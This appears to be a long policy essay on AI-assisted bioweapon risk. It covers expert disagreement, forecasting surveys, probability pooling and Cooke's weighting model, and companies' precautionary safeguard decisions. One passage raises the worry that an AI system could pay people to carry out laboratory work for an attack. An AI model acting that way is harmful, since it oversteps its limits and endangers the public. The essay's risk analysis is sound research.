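| Drew Endy, Stanford | Synthetic biology | Models such as Claude have so far had a fairly limited effect on risk, but specialised biology models could change that | How much difference do today's chatbots make? |
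| François Belloux | Biology | Biological weapons are hard to direct and awkward to use, so attackers have better options | Would an attacker choose this weapon? |
| Steph Guerra, RAND | Biosecurity policy | Governments should build several layers of defence before the danger becomes undeniable | What should governments do? |

Relman and Endy gave their views to *The New York Times*, and both accounts have since circulated second-hand. *AI DIY Bioweapons, International Law, and the Essential Problem of Attribution*, from the newsletter Armageddon Prose, reprints part of Relman's interview. Relman had tested the chatbot for its developer before its release and thought the safeguards the company then added were insufficient. A confidentiality agreement prevented him from naming the model, so other experts cannot repeat his test or check whether later versions behave differently. The account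 of Endy's view comes from a Greek summary, enikos.gr's *New York Times*.

El Destape, an Argentine news site, gives Belloux's view without naming a source. It probably drew on a September article by Jessica Hamzelou, which MIT Technology Review also published in Japanese as *AIが生物兵器を生む日*. El Destape also reports that Jason Kelly, of the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks, tried letting GPT-5 run a laboratory, and that the staff refused to hand over substances it requested. Olivia Scharfman, of the Institute for Progress, worries that an AI system could pay someone to do the work. The staff's refusal is weak evidence against this, since an attacker would look for less scrupulous people.

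Esvelt and Guerra wrote as individuals. In September, Esvelt publicly asked colleagues not to "casually assert with confidence that nothing biological could bring down civilization" (quoted in Noahpinion). Guerra (2026) made her case in *Newly created viruses are a warning*, published in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*.

Second-hand accounts can also assign a view to the wrong community. Wain-Hobson attributes to Esvelt the statement that experts like him are "very, very worried". But the statement is probably from Céline Gounder, a physician and epidemiologist. *Anthropic report* (Gounder, 2026), published on the day of Anthropic's disclosure, has a heading with almost the same wording. If the statement is hers, anyone using Wain-Hobson's essay to count opinions by field would count it under evolutionary engineering, Esvelt's field, instead of epidemiology.

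Esvelt's argument about numbers depends on why designs fail. If each of 100 designs had a 1% chance of working and the chances were independent, the probability that at least one worked would be 63%. But if the main obstacle were the attacker's lack of laboratory skill, he would probably fail with all 100 for the same reason. Esvelt and a historian of weapons programmes could therefore disagree about the danger even if they agreed about the designs.

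Belloux's doubts are about motive, and other specialists share them. More people have advanced training in biology than 25 years ago, but the anthrax letters of 2001 remain the deadliest biological attack in modern American history, according to Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*. Steph Batalis, a researcher at Georgetown University, told Transformer that people who have the skill do not necessarily want to use it. Neither Relman's test nor Esvelt's argument addresses motive.

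Relman, Esvelt and Guerra all signed the *Statement on Biosecurity Risks*, which the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, developed with an international forum. The statement separates the risk that AI will make existing weapons easier to produce from the risk that it will make worse ones possible. It says that, without sufficient safeguards, misuse of AI to design more dangerous pathogens could become feasible within a few years, although the timing is uncertain. Endy and Belloux did not sign, but that does not mean they refused to. Endy's concern about biology models looks compatible with most of the statement.

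### Evidence and conformity

Parry and colleagues surveyed a group of experts and forecasters twice about biological risk. In the first survey, the middle half of respondents put the chance of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 between 0.005% and 1%, a 200-fold range. Three months later, respondents saw the results of Active Site's trial and one another's forecasts, then answered again, and the range narrowed notably.

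Because respondents saw the results and the forecasts together, nobody can say exactly how much each affected their estimates. Some clues suggest the trial mattered. The median risk estimate fell, whereas conformity alone would have moved people towards the median without necessarily shifting it. Respondents also lowered their estimates of whether novices could make a virus by much more than their estimates of outbreak risk. We would expect this if they were responding to the trial, which was more relevant to the first question.

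Other results are harder to explain by the trial alone. The 15 people who had predicted the trial best should have been less surprised by its results, yet they were as likely as respondents in general to lower their estimates of outbreak risk (40% did so). Their median estimate fell from 0.18% to 0.10%, further from everyone else's, so simple conformity does not explain this either, though 15 people are too few to settle the matter.

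The few respondents who raised their risk estimates may have been moving towards their colleagues' estimates, or reacting to other AI news in the three months between the surveys. Twelve people did not answer the second survey, and if they held extreme views, the range would have narrowed without anyone changing their mind.

The forecasts for a repeat of the trial in 2026 show the clearest sign of conformity, or at least of anchoring on a single number. The middle half of respondents expected between 6% and 7.5% of novices with AI models to succeed. The original trial was too small to justify such a narrow range, and the repeat would use newer models. People who assessed that evidence independently would probably have disagreed more.

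Agreement can create false confidence when people reach it by seeing each other's answers. In an experiment that Jan Lorenz and colleagues published in 2011, students estimated facts such as crime figures and could revise their answers. Students who saw other people's estimates converged and became more confident, but the group did not become more accurate. A company that surveys its experts twice could find out whether evidence or colleagues' opinions changed their answers by randomly assigning them to see only the new evidence, only their colleagues' answers, or both.

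### Adversarial collaboration

In an adversarial collaboration, researchers who disagree design a study together. Each side states in advance what it expects and which results would count against its view, and they publish the results jointly, often with help from a neutral arbiter. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman promoted the method as an alternative to exchanges of hostile articles. He and Ralph Hertwig tried it in 2001 on a dispute about errors in judging probability, with Barbara Mellers as arbiter. They still interpreted the results differently, but they had agreed on the experiments.

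The Forecasting Research Institute used a related method in 2024 to study disagreement about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. It brought together 22 people, some very concerned about AI and some sceptical, and asked them to find questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change their minds. The concerned group finished with a median estimate of 20% and the sceptics with 0.12%, and neither group moved much towards the other. Learning the answer to one of the best questions they found would be expected to close only about 5% of the gap.

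The two groups' estimates for the next thousand years were much closer. The sceptics' median probability that AI would have severe effects on humanity, such as extinction or a major fall in population, was 30%, and the concerned group's was 40%. Much of their disagreement therefore seems to have been about timing, which was not clear from the headline estimates of 20% and 0.12%. On this limited record, adversarial collaboration is better at showing what people disagree about than at ending the disagreement.

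The tacit knowledge dispute looks more suitable, because a laboratory trial can test much of it within months. Brent and McKelvey could agree on a harmless task with Vogel and Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, then randomly assign novices to work with written sources, with a current AI model, or with an experienced instructor beside them. If the novices with a model did nearly as well as those with an instructor, Vogel and Ben Ouagrham-Gormley would have to accept that text could replace much hands-on teaching. If they did no better than the novices with written sources, Brent and McKelvey would have to accept that accurate advice was not enough.

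The two sides would also have to agree on how long the trial should last, record the versions of the AI models, and say when newer models would make the result out of date.

### Airborne COVID-19

Adversarial collaboration works only if both communities take part. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, aerosol scientists, who study how small particles move through air, had little influence on official advice, although they were among the people who knew most about how the virus might spread. The World Health Organization (WHO) was advised on the subject mainly by specialists in infection control, who prevent disease from spreading in hospitals. On 28 March 2020, WHO announced on social media that COVID-19 was not airborne. In early April, the physicist Lidia Morawska and about three dozen colleagues appealed directly to WHO. By July, 239 scientists had backed an open letter that she wrote with Donald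 Milton, an expert on airborne infection.

The two communities looked for different kinds of proof. Infection-control specialists relied on patterns of illness. Measles, which they accepted as airborne, spread much faster than early COVID-19, and many hospital workers in ordinary surgical masks seemed to avoid infection. They also wanted researchers to recover infectious virus from the air. Aerosol scientists started from the physics of breathing and talking, which release particles small enough to float, and then examined outbreaks. At a choir rehearsal in Washington State in March 2020, 52 of the 60 people who sang with one infected person probably or certainly caught the virus.

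A mistaken number in medical guidance made the disagreement worse. Many guidelines classed particles wider than five micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre) as droplets that soon fall to the ground, although much larger particles can stay in the air. Katherine Randall and colleagues later traced the figure to research on tuberculosis. They concluded that medical writers had apparently confused the size of particle that reaches deep into the lungs with the size that stays in the air.

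The communities were also partly answering different questions. Physicists used "airborne" to describe how a virus travelled. When hospitals classed a virus as airborne, they also had to take precautions such as using special rooms and close-fitting respirators. An infection-control specialist who called COVID-19 airborne was in effect recommending scarce equipment that many hospitals lacked, so values and practical concerns affected what looked like a purely scientific judgement.

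In July 2020, WHO said it could not rule out airborne spread in crowded, badly ventilated rooms. Its public guidance did not clearly describe such spread until 30 April 2021, nearly 13 months after the aerosol scientists' first appeal. WHO began using the word "airborne" for COVID-19 in December 2021, almost 21 months after denying that the term applied. Meanwhile, many public campaigns emphasized washing hands and cleaning surfaces more than ventilation. Nobody knows how many infections earlier advice would have prevented.

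The case of the aerosol scientists supports choosing a panel's fields by the mechanism in dispute and asking each field what it would accept as proof. It gives little reason to believe experts just because they were excluded, since people remember the aerosol scientists for being right and have forgotten many excluded groups who were wrong. On AI and biology, the positions may be reversed, with the excluded experts less worried than those consulted. Biosecurity specialists already advise AI companies, while many of the biologists who doubt the danger work elsewhere. A panel that leaves those biologists out could miss reasons for reassurance.

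Researchers could also study millions of COVID-19 infections, and the basic physics of how the virus spread did not change while they argued. Nobody can study epidemics that AI has helped to cause, because none are known, and a dispute about one model may still be unresolved when a better model replaces it. The harm from an unnecessary precaution also differs. Opening a window would have done little harm if the aerosol scientists had been wrong, but an AI company that wrongly blocks questions about viruses may delay vaccine research.

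## Combining the judgements of several communities

Better definitions and new trials can narrow a disagreement without ending it. Suppose virologists put the annual chance of an AI-assisted epidemic at 0.1%, terrorism scholars put it at 3%, and neither group will revise its estimate further. An official who needs one probability has to combine the two by a stated rule. A simple average gives 1.55%, while the geometric mean gives about 0.55%. A government that has promised to act on any risk above 1% would therefore act on the first figure but not the second.

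### Averaging probabilities or odds

Statisticians call the simple average a linear pool. Each estimate p gets a weight w, and the weights add up to 1:

pooled probability = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

The alternative, the logarithmic pool, uses odds instead of probabilities. Each expert's odds, o, are raised to the power of that expert's weight, and the results multiply together:

pooled odds = o₁^w₁ × o₂^w₂ × … × oₙ^wₙ

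With equal weights, the combined odds are the geometric mean of the two communities' odds. The virologists' odds are 1 to 999 and the terrorism scholars' are about 1 to 32. The square root of their product is about 1 to 180, or a probability of about 0.55%.

Very low estimates affect the logarithmic pool much more than the linear pool. If the virologists said one in a billion instead of 0.1%, the linear pool would fall only from 1.55% to 1.5%, but the logarithmic pool would fall from 0.55% to about 1 in 180,000. If they said zero, the logarithmic pool would be zero whatever the terrorism scholars said. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) describes this sensitivity as a strength and reports that logarithmic pooling typically beats linear pooling on real-world data. But researchers can compare the rules only on questions with known answers, so the comparison is a weak guide to rare catastrophes.

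The linear pool is exactly right if only one of the two communities is correct and each is equally likely to be. A 50% chance that the true figure is 3% makes the overall risk at least 1.5%, however low the other estimate is. *Average probabilities, not log odds* considers a similar case, in which someone who knows nothing about a subject hears 1% from one expert and 10% from another. The linear pool gives 5.5% and the logarithmic pool 3.2%. Expected deaths rise in proportion to probability, so an official who is deciding whether to take a precaution against them, and doesn't know whom to believe, has good reason to use the linear pool.

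The logarithmic pool handles new evidence better than averaging does, because its result doesn't depend on whether the estimates are updated before or after they are combined. Suppose police uncover a plot, and everyone agrees that this multiplies the odds of an epidemic by ten. If each group updates its own estimate, the virologists move to about 1% and the terrorism scholars to 24%, and their average is 12.3%. If the official averages the old estimates and then updates, the answer is 13.6%. The logarithmic pool gives 5.3% in either order. *Fusion of Probability Density Functions* (2022) states as a general theorem that the order makes no difference for this pool.

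But the logarithmic pool can give a different answer when someone divides the outcomes more finely. Suppose two virologists each put the chance of an epidemic at 3%. One gives 2.9% to an epidemic from a known virus and 0.1% to one from a new virus, and the other gives the reverse. An analyst who uses the logarithmic pool on their answers to the yes-or-no question gets 3%, but pooling all three outcomes (known virus, new virus, no epidemic) and rescaling them to add up to 100% gives 1.1%. The linear pool gives 3% both ways. *Aggregating incoherent agents who disagree* (2017) finds that each rule passes where the other fails across several such tests.

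*No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* (2022) describes a theorem by Eric Neyman and Tim Roughgarden that matches every proper scoring rule with one pooling rule. The Brier score matches the linear pool, and the logarithmic score matches the logarithmic pool.

For the epidemic claim, the linear pool is the safer default because one overconfident community cannot pull the combined estimate close to zero by giving a tiny probability. However, one community can still mislead the official by pushing the estimate too high. If the terrorism scholars said 60%, the average would be about 30% even if the virologists stayed at 0.1%.

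Ranges need more care to combine than single probabilities. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) describes two experts whose 90% ranges run from 0 to 1 and from 10 to 11. Averaging the end points gives a range of 5 to 6, which neither expert thinks likely. Averaging the full probability distributions keeps both possibilities. In a real case, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of ground beef had tested positive for *Salmonella*. The true number was 200. The average of the experts' median estimates was 533, while the median of their averaged distributions was close to 200.

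### Why head counts mislead

Suppose that 30 virologists each estimate 0.1% and three terrorism scholars each estimate 3%. Weighting each person equally gives an average of 0.36%, which mainly reflects how many virologists agreed to take part. Weighting each community equally gives 1.55%.

Counting people would make sense if their errors were independent. Suppose instead that every expert's error has the same variance, σ², and that the errors of any two experts have a correlation of r. The variance of the average of n experts is then

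σ² × (1 + (n − 1)r) ÷ n

The average of m independent experts has a variance of σ² ÷ m. Setting the two equal shows how many independent experts the group is worth:

m = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r)

If the correlation between experts' errors, r, is 0.3, 30 experts count as about three independent ones. A thousand count as 3.3, and no number of them can count as more than 1/r. Clemen and Winkler (1985) derived limits of this kind in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, for sources whose errors have a joint normal distribution.

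By this measure, three terrorism scholars with the same correlation count as 1.9 independent ones. Weighting the virologists by 3.1 and the terrorism scholars by 1.9 gives a pooled risk of about 1.2%. If 30 more virologists joined and also said 0.1%, the per-person average would fall to 0.24%, but the weighted figure would still be about 1.2%. This calculation assumes the two communities' errors are unrelated and equally large. Nobody has measured r for judgements about uplift. However, the virologists' median forecasts for Active Site's trial were several times too high, which suggests that members of one field can share an error.

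One vote per community is therefore closer to the weighted answer here than one vote per person, but someone still has to decide what counts as a community. If coronavirus and influenza specialists counted as separate communities, the average would fall from 1.55% to 1.07% without anyone changing their estimate. It would be better to group people by the evidence they rely on than by job title. *Combining Overlapping Information* traces the dependence between experts to the information they share, so a virologist and an evaluator who rely on the same laboratory trial may be less independent than two virologists who work on different problems.

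Organisers can reduce some of this dependence. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) describes a workshop whose organisers put people from the same organisation in different discussion groups. This stops one employer's view from dominating a group, but the members may still have read the same papers.

Averaging can also fail even when errors are independent. Cooke (2026), in *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts*, finds that experts' errors have very fat tails: huge misses are much more common than under a normal distribution. His simulations show that averages of such numbers may not stabilise as more people join. A few extreme answers affect a median less.

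Goldman's measure gives extra weight to independent agreement, but neither pooling rule does. Suppose everyone starts from a risk of 1%. A virologist has laboratory results that triple the odds, and a terrorism scholar has unrelated evidence from recent plots that also triples them. Each estimates 2.9%, and so do both pooling rules. Someone who knew both pieces of evidence would estimate 8.3%. If the two experts had read the same report, 2.9% would be right. Whoever pools the estimates cannot tell these cases apart without also knowing the experts' reasons.

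### Cooke's classical model

Equal weights are only a default. Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft University of Technology, developed the classical model, which sets weights by testing the experts. Calleo (2026) describes its steps in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*.

The analyst begins with seed questions, whose answers the analyst knows but the experts don't. For each one, an expert gives a low, a middle and a high number, which the expert thinks the true answer has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below. If the expert is well calibrated, then over 20 seed questions about one answer should fall below the low number, nine between the low and middle numbers, nine between the middle and high numbers, and one above the high number.

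The calibration score measures how far the actual counts depart from that pattern. With N questions, if s is the observed share of answers in each of the four intervals and p is the expected share, the analyst calculates

T = 2N × the sum of s × ln(s/p) over the four intervals

and looks up the chance that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a T at least as large. Take two invented experts. The first has counts of 2, 8, 8 and 2 and scores about 0.62. The second has counts of 4, 6, 6 and 4, which means that eight of the 20 answers fell outside ranges that should have missed only two. That expert scores about 0.006.

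An expert could protect this score by giving very wide ranges, so the analyst also calculates an information score, which rises as an expert's ranges narrow. Each expert's weight is proportional to their calibration score multiplied by their information score, but anyone whose calibration score falls below a cut-off gets no weight. The analyst chooses the cut-off that gives the combined forecast the best score on the seed questions, then uses the weights in a linear pool for the real questions. If the two invented experts had equal information scores and both passed the cut-off, the first would get about 100 times the second's weight.

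Such steep weights make sense only if experts differ in skill. Cooke and colleagues examined 49 studies with 530 experts, about three-quarters of whom would fail a calibration test at the usual 5% level. To check whether differences between experts were due to luck, they shuffled each panel's answers among its members 1,000 times. In 20 of the 49 studies, the real panel had a higher average calibration score than 95% of its shuffled versions, whereas luck alone would produce two or three such studies. Cooke writes in the American magazine Resources that good expert forecasting "does not correlate with citations, status, or blue ribbons". This is further reason to trust track records over credentials when applying Goldman's criteria.

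### Tests against equal weights

Cooke's method beat equal weights in 44 of 45 early comparisons, but *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) points out that researchers had used the same seed questions to set the weights and to test them. They had also judged the results by the formula that produces the weights.

Cooke and colleagues answered the first objection by using about 80% of each study's seed questions to set the weights and the rest to test them. Performance weights scored higher than equal weights in 42 of the 49 studies, and the typical score was 1.63 times as high. The gain came from narrower ranges, as performance weights did slightly worse on calibration alone, averaging 0.43 compared with 0.54 for equal weights. The combined score is still Cooke's own formula, which gives narrow ranges higher scores. An official who mainly fears underestimating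 a catastrophe might prefer the wider ranges.

Cooke and colleagues also tested single best guesses on all the seed questions, including those that set the weights. They report that performance weighting brought predictions 65% closer to the truth than averaging experts' middle estimates, and that equally weighted distributions brought them 46% closer. These percentages come from error ratios of 1.65 and 1.46, so the errors were about 39% and 32% smaller. Most of the improvement therefore came from asking experts for full ranges and combining those properly. Weighting experts by performance cut the remaining error by only about 12%.

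The weights can also be unstable. In a 2018 study of ice sheets with 20 experts and 16 seed questions, Cooke and colleagues tried all 560 ways of choosing 13 questions to set the weights. Eight experts received some weight at least once, and seven of them ranged from no weight to all of it, depending on the questions. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) cites a calculation by Bolger and Rowe that detecting a difference of 0.1 in calibration would take 1,546 judgements. The 49 studies averaged about 12 seed questions each.

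Related questions supply less information than their number suggests. Calleo reanalysed two panels on political violence and terrorism, whose seed questions often asked for the same quantity in several regions. In one panel, eight of the 21 questions were about terrorist attacks in 2016, each in a different region. An unexpected worldwide surge would make an expert wrong on many of them at once. Calleo estimates that the 21 questions gave about as much information as 11 independent ones, and the other panel's 18 about as much as 13, but these estimates depend heavily on assumptions about how the questions are related.

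In the panel with 21 questions, all 15 experts whom Calleo scored had calibration scores below 0.001, yet the standard method gave one of them 98% of the weight. Correcting for related questions reduced that expert's weight to 85%. This expert was the best member of a badly calibrated panel, but an official who saw only the weighted result might not have realised how poor the whole panel was.

### Finding seed questions for AI risk

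For AI-assisted epidemics, seed questions must come from nearby subjects. Cooke and colleagues advise describing the real question as an experiment possible in principle, which often reminds people of similar measurements that someone has made but not published. For laboratory ability, an analyst could ask about unpublished results from training courses or uplift trials. AI companies hold many such results and could ask virologists and evaluators to predict them before release. For willingness to attack, an intelligence agency could ask terrorism scholars about counts in its files, if it were willing to reveal the answers afterwards.

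Scores on AI tests would be easier to collect, but they would often share a cause. If a new generation of models did much better than expected, an expert might underestimate all 20 scores for the same reason and look far worse calibrated than they would on 20 unrelated questions. Experts also have limited time. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), nine cybersecurity experts each had to give 50 estimates, with ranges and reasons, for a single ransomware scenario. Seed questions would add to that work.

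Cooke's method is more useful for choosing among virologists than between virologists and terrorism scholars. Calleo warns that calibration scores from different sets of seed questions are not on the same scale. If virologists answer questions about laboratories and terrorism scholars answer questions about plots, their scores cannot show which community deserves more weight. If everyone answers the same mixed set, the result depends on how many questions of each kind the analyst includes.

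### Assigning each factor to a field

An official can avoid part of that choice by asking each community only about the part of the claim it studies, as in Righetti's six-parameter model. Suppose a STEM graduate is dangerous only if they are able to make a harmful virus and willing to try in a given year. Virologists and terrorism scholars each estimate both factors, and an analyst multiplies them as if they were independent. All figures in the table are invented.

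| Method | Able to make a virus | Would try in a year | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virologists only | 1% | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 million |
| Terrorism scholars only | 10% | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 100 million |
| Linear pool of the two products | | | About 1 in 18 million |
| Linear pool of each factor, then multiply | 5.5% | About 1 in 200,000 | About 1 in 3.6 million |
| Logarithmic pool of each factor, then multiply | About 3.2% | 1 in 1 million | About 1 in 31 million |
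| Ability from virologists, willingness from terrorism scholars | 1% | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 1 billion |

Taking each factor from the field that studies it gives a result below both communities' own totals, so no weighted average of those totals, linear or logarithmic, could have produced it. The result is lower because each community knew how high one barrier was but guessed that the other was lower than the specialists in that barrier believed. Among 20 million STEM graduates, the virologists' total implies two capable attackers a year, while the factors taken from each field's specialists imply one every 50 years.

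If each field instead gave the higher estimate for its own factor, the result would be above both totals. For example, swapping the two communities' figures in the table gives 1 in a million. Assigning each factor to its own field therefore doesn't favour low or high estimates, but it depends on each field being right about its own subject. Active Site's trial and the political violence panel are both reasons to check this before relying on a specialist's number.

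The method also requires the fields to describe the same people. Murray and colleagues warn that experts who estimate narrow steps may each imagine a different mechanism, so the combined result describes no coherent scenario. A virologist might picture a graduate working alone for three months, while a terrorism scholar pictures a member of an organised group.

### When the factors depend on each other

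As with Righetti's parameters, the multiplication works only if the second factor takes account of the first:

P(able and willing) = P(able) × P(willing, given able)

The terrorism scholars' estimate of 1 in 10 million is probably an average over all graduates, since very few of the people they have studied could make a virus. Suppose graduates with the ability are 20 times as likely to try as the rest, perhaps because success seems realistic to them. If the overall average stays the same, about 1 in 60 million graduates are both able and willing, which is 17 times the assigned result. If everyone willing to try also had the ability, the share would be 1 in 10 million. The share could also be lower than the assigned result, for example if people with advanced skills were less willing to try because they had better careers to lose.

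A shared cause can produce the same error even if ability and willingness are unrelated among individuals. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a very capable AI model becomes public. Without it, 0.5% of graduates have the ability and 1 in 20 million would try. With it, both figures are 11 times as high. The averages are still 1% and 1 in 10 million, and multiplying them gives 1 in 1 billion. But the correct average of the product is about 1 in 300 million, more than three times as high, because ability and willingness are both high in the same future.

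Asking each panel conditional questions can deal with both problems. *A conditional independence framework for coherent modularized inference* (2018) describes systems in which each panel gives probabilities only for its own subject, for each possible state of the parts that affect it. Terrorism scholars would estimate willingness separately for people who could and couldn't make a virus, and for futures with and without the capable model. Virologists would estimate how many people had the ability, so the terrorism scholars would not need to know. This still assumes that, once those states are fixed, nothing else links the two panels' answers.

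*A decision support system for addressing food security in the UK* (2020) applies this approach to a real policy problem. The panels first agree on a narrative of what might happen. Each panel then models one part of the food system and accepts the other panels' models for the rest. *Coherent combination of probabilistic outputs for group decision making* (2017) warns that combining panels' results without such care can lead to the wrong decision. For uplift, the person overseeing the panels would have to define the states, and a missing state could hide the dependence that matters most.

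### Publishing the separate estimates

Readers can't tell from a single pooled number which factors the communities disagree about. In the invented example, the communities differ by a factor of 10 on ability and 100 on willingness, so research on willingness might do more to resolve the disagreement. But the pooled figure of 1 in 18 million could also come from two communities that agreed on every factor.

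*Four Common Simplifications of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis*, a study of river restoration, argues that large differences between experts may reflect different schools of thought. It suggests that running the assessment separately with each set of judgements may be better than combining them. Jackson and colleagues point out that two risk models may give very different estimates of harm but rank precautions in the same order. An official can then choose a precaution without deciding which estimate is right.

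The strongest argument for a pooled number is that decision-makers often need one, for example to compare biological risk with other dangers. Officials who receive only a table of disagreements may also pick the estimate that suits them. A company or government could publish each community's estimates for each factor, with the number of people who gave them, alongside a pooled figure and the rule and weights used to calculate it. Readers could then check whether another reasonable rule would put the risk on the other side of a threshold.

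Some estimates shouldn't go into the table. In *Use (and abuse) of expert elicitation in support of decision making*, Morgan (2014) holds that one should establish that a topic has real experts before asking for probabilities. In *Policy relevant Results from an Expert Elicitation on the Human Health Risks*, which concerned two flame retardants, participants complained that they could mark "very low confidence" but not that a question was outside their expertise. A virologist's guess about how many people would attempt an attack counts as much in an average as an informed estimate. If the virologist could leave the answer blank, the official would see that the question still needed someone else.

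## Deciding while experts still disagree

An official can combine every community's estimates properly and still not know whether to restrict a model. Virologists and evaluators can study the scientific question of how much uplift the model gives, but how much is too much is a policy question, because the answer depends on what people would give up to avoid an epidemic. A company that asks a panel whether a model is "safe enough to release" asks both questions at once. A panellist who answers no may be giving an opinion about the model or about how much risk people should accept.

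### The cost of each kind of error

The two questions are hard to separate completely. In *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953), the philosopher Richard Rudner argued that evidence never proves a hypothesis beyond doubt, so a scientist who accepts one has to judge that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it must be depends on how bad a mistake would be. Rudner wanted much better evidence that a drug contained no lethal dose of a poison than that a batch of belt buckles had no defects. Philosophers call the chance of making such a mistake inductive risk.

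Let p be the probability that a model gives dangerous uplift. Let F be the cost of adding safeguards if it does not (a false alarm), and M the net harm from leaving them off if it does (a miss). A company that adds the safeguards expects to lose (1 − p) × F, and one that leaves them off expects to lose p × M. Adding them is better when

p > F ÷ (F + M)

When dangerous uplift is neither shown nor ruled out, how likely it must be to justify safeguards depends on how bad it would be to omit needed safeguards compared with adding unneeded ones. If the two mistakes would be equally bad, the company should wait until dangerous uplift is more likely than not. If omitting needed safeguards would be 19 times as bad, the company should act once the probability is above 5%.

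Richard Jeffrey, another American philosopher, objected in 1956 that scientists need not accept or reject hypotheses, because they can report probabilities and let other people decide what to do. This is good advice for a virologist on a panel, but she may have to make value judgements before she has a probability to report. Heather Douglas showed this in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000) with studies of dioxins, a group of toxic chemicals. Pathologists who examined the same slides of rat livers at different times counted different numbers of tumours, because some slides were borderline. Calling a borderline slide cancerous risks needless regulation, while calling it healthy risks harm to the public.

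Specialists who grade attack plans also have to decide how to treat borderline cases. Failing every borderline plan makes the AI model look safer, while passing them all makes it look more dangerous. Companies could ask for grades under both rules and publish both sets of results, so that officials could see how much the results depend on the graders' caution.

### Comparing a safeguard's benefit with its cost

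Weighing errors this way implies that a safeguard is worth adopting if the expected harm it prevents outweighs the money it costs and the research it delays. Righetti estimates that a model that could coach novices in the laboratory and help plan an attack would add 12,000 deaths a year if nobody added safeguards. He values each death at $8.75 million, based on US government guidance, which puts the added harm at about $100 billion a year. His reviewers' median estimates imply 6,000 added deaths a year, or about $50 billion.

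A safeguard that removed half the added risk would therefore be worth about $50 billion a year on Righetti's figures and $25 billion on the reviewers'. The disagreement changes the decision only if the safeguard costs between $25 billion and $50 billion, because a cheaper one would be worth adopting on both sets of figures and a more expensive one on neither.

| Source of estimate | Added deaths a year | Worth of halving the added risk, at $8.75 million per death | At $3 million per death |
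|---|---|---|---|
| Righetti | 12,000 | About $50 billion | $18 billion |
| All eleven reviewers | 6,000 | About $25 billion | $9 billion |
| Six experts only | 2,000 | About $9 billion | $3 billion |

The last column uses another value per death that Righetti considers. He calls the choice "a normative assumption" and lists alternatives as low as $1.3 million, which would divide every figure in the third column by nearly seven. That is more than the largest gap between the estimates of deaths. An official could settle the scientific dispute and still get the wrong answer by choosing a value per death carelessly.

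The rule also requires average harm, but these death tolls are medians, which are much lower than the averages. If the estimates are as skewed as their published ranges suggest, halving the added risk would be worth roughly $220 billion a year using Righetti's figures and $135 billion using the reviewers'. A safeguard costing $100 billion would then pass the test in both cases, although it fails in both when medians are used.

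All these amounts assume that the model has the dangerous ability, which no trial has yet shown. Suppose a safeguard costs $1 billion a year and would be worth $25 billion if the model had the ability. The safeguard is then worth adopting if the chance that the model has the ability is above 4%. If the safeguard would be worth $50 billion, the threshold falls to 2%. This calculation is the best argument for acting on a risk that nobody has demonstrated.

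The benefit shrinks if attackers can switch to an unprotected model, so halving the total risk would probably require most leading developers to adopt similar safeguards. The benefit grows if models gain more dangerous abilities. In Righetti's second scenario, the model also helps find a virus as dangerous as the one that caused COVID-19. He estimates that this would add 50,000 deaths a year, while the six experts' medians imply about 63,000. The experts saw less reason than Righetti for safeguards in the first scenario but more in the second.

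### How companies have ruled

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections, which include stronger security against theft of the model and filters that block help with biological weapons. These protections were meant for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make or obtain such weapons. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 could do this. In *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, Jared Kaplan, the company's chief scientist, told Perrigo that it wanted to "bias towards caution" when it could not rule the risk out.

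The main evidence was a trial with 8 to 10 people in each group, who had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. According to Anthropic, the consulting firm Deloitte scored the plans, and the average was 25% for people with only the internet and 63% for people who also had Opus 4, a ratio of 2.53. Anthropic had estimated in its threat analysis that a ratio of 2.8 or less would keep the risk acceptable, and that a ratio of 5 or more would create significant additional risk. The result was within the acceptable range, and every participant made critical errors, but Anthropic judged it too close to the limit to rule out the need for ASL-3.

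That judgement was reasonable for such a small trial. Anthropic reported the internet group's average as 25%, plus or minus 13 points, and an average of 22.5% would have raised the ratio to 2.8. The upper limit made less sense, because five times 25% is 125%, which no model could have reached in this trial.

Other evidence was more worrying. Opus 4 scored 0.83 on one of two long virology tasks, above the 0.80 that Anthropic treated as a sign of dangerous ability, and 0.72 on the other. Deloitte's biosecurity specialists questioned the model for three days and found substantially more risk in some parts of the process, but they also saw errors that would have stopped many attackers. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) says that some outside testers thought Opus 4 performed "qualitatively differently" from any model they had tested before.

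Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections* says that the company might remove or adjust the protections if further testing showed that the model had not crossed the threshold, but not what test result would be enough. Ho and Berg, in *Do the Biorisk Evaluations of AI Labs Actually Measure the Risk*, asked how Anthropic had reached its conclusion and what such tests measure. By the time it released Claude Opus 4.5 later that year, Anthropic was running trials for the next level, ASL-4.

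OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025 about ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and carry out multi-step tasks. Its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) rates the system "High" for biological and chemical risk, which OpenAI defines as an ability to meaningfully help a novice create severe biological harm. The company said it did "not have definitive evidence" of this ability but was taking a precautionary approach. That statement does not indicate what evidence would have led to a lower rating. AI Agent Index's *ChatGPT Agent* lists SecureBio as the outside tester for biology, but OpenAI made the decision.

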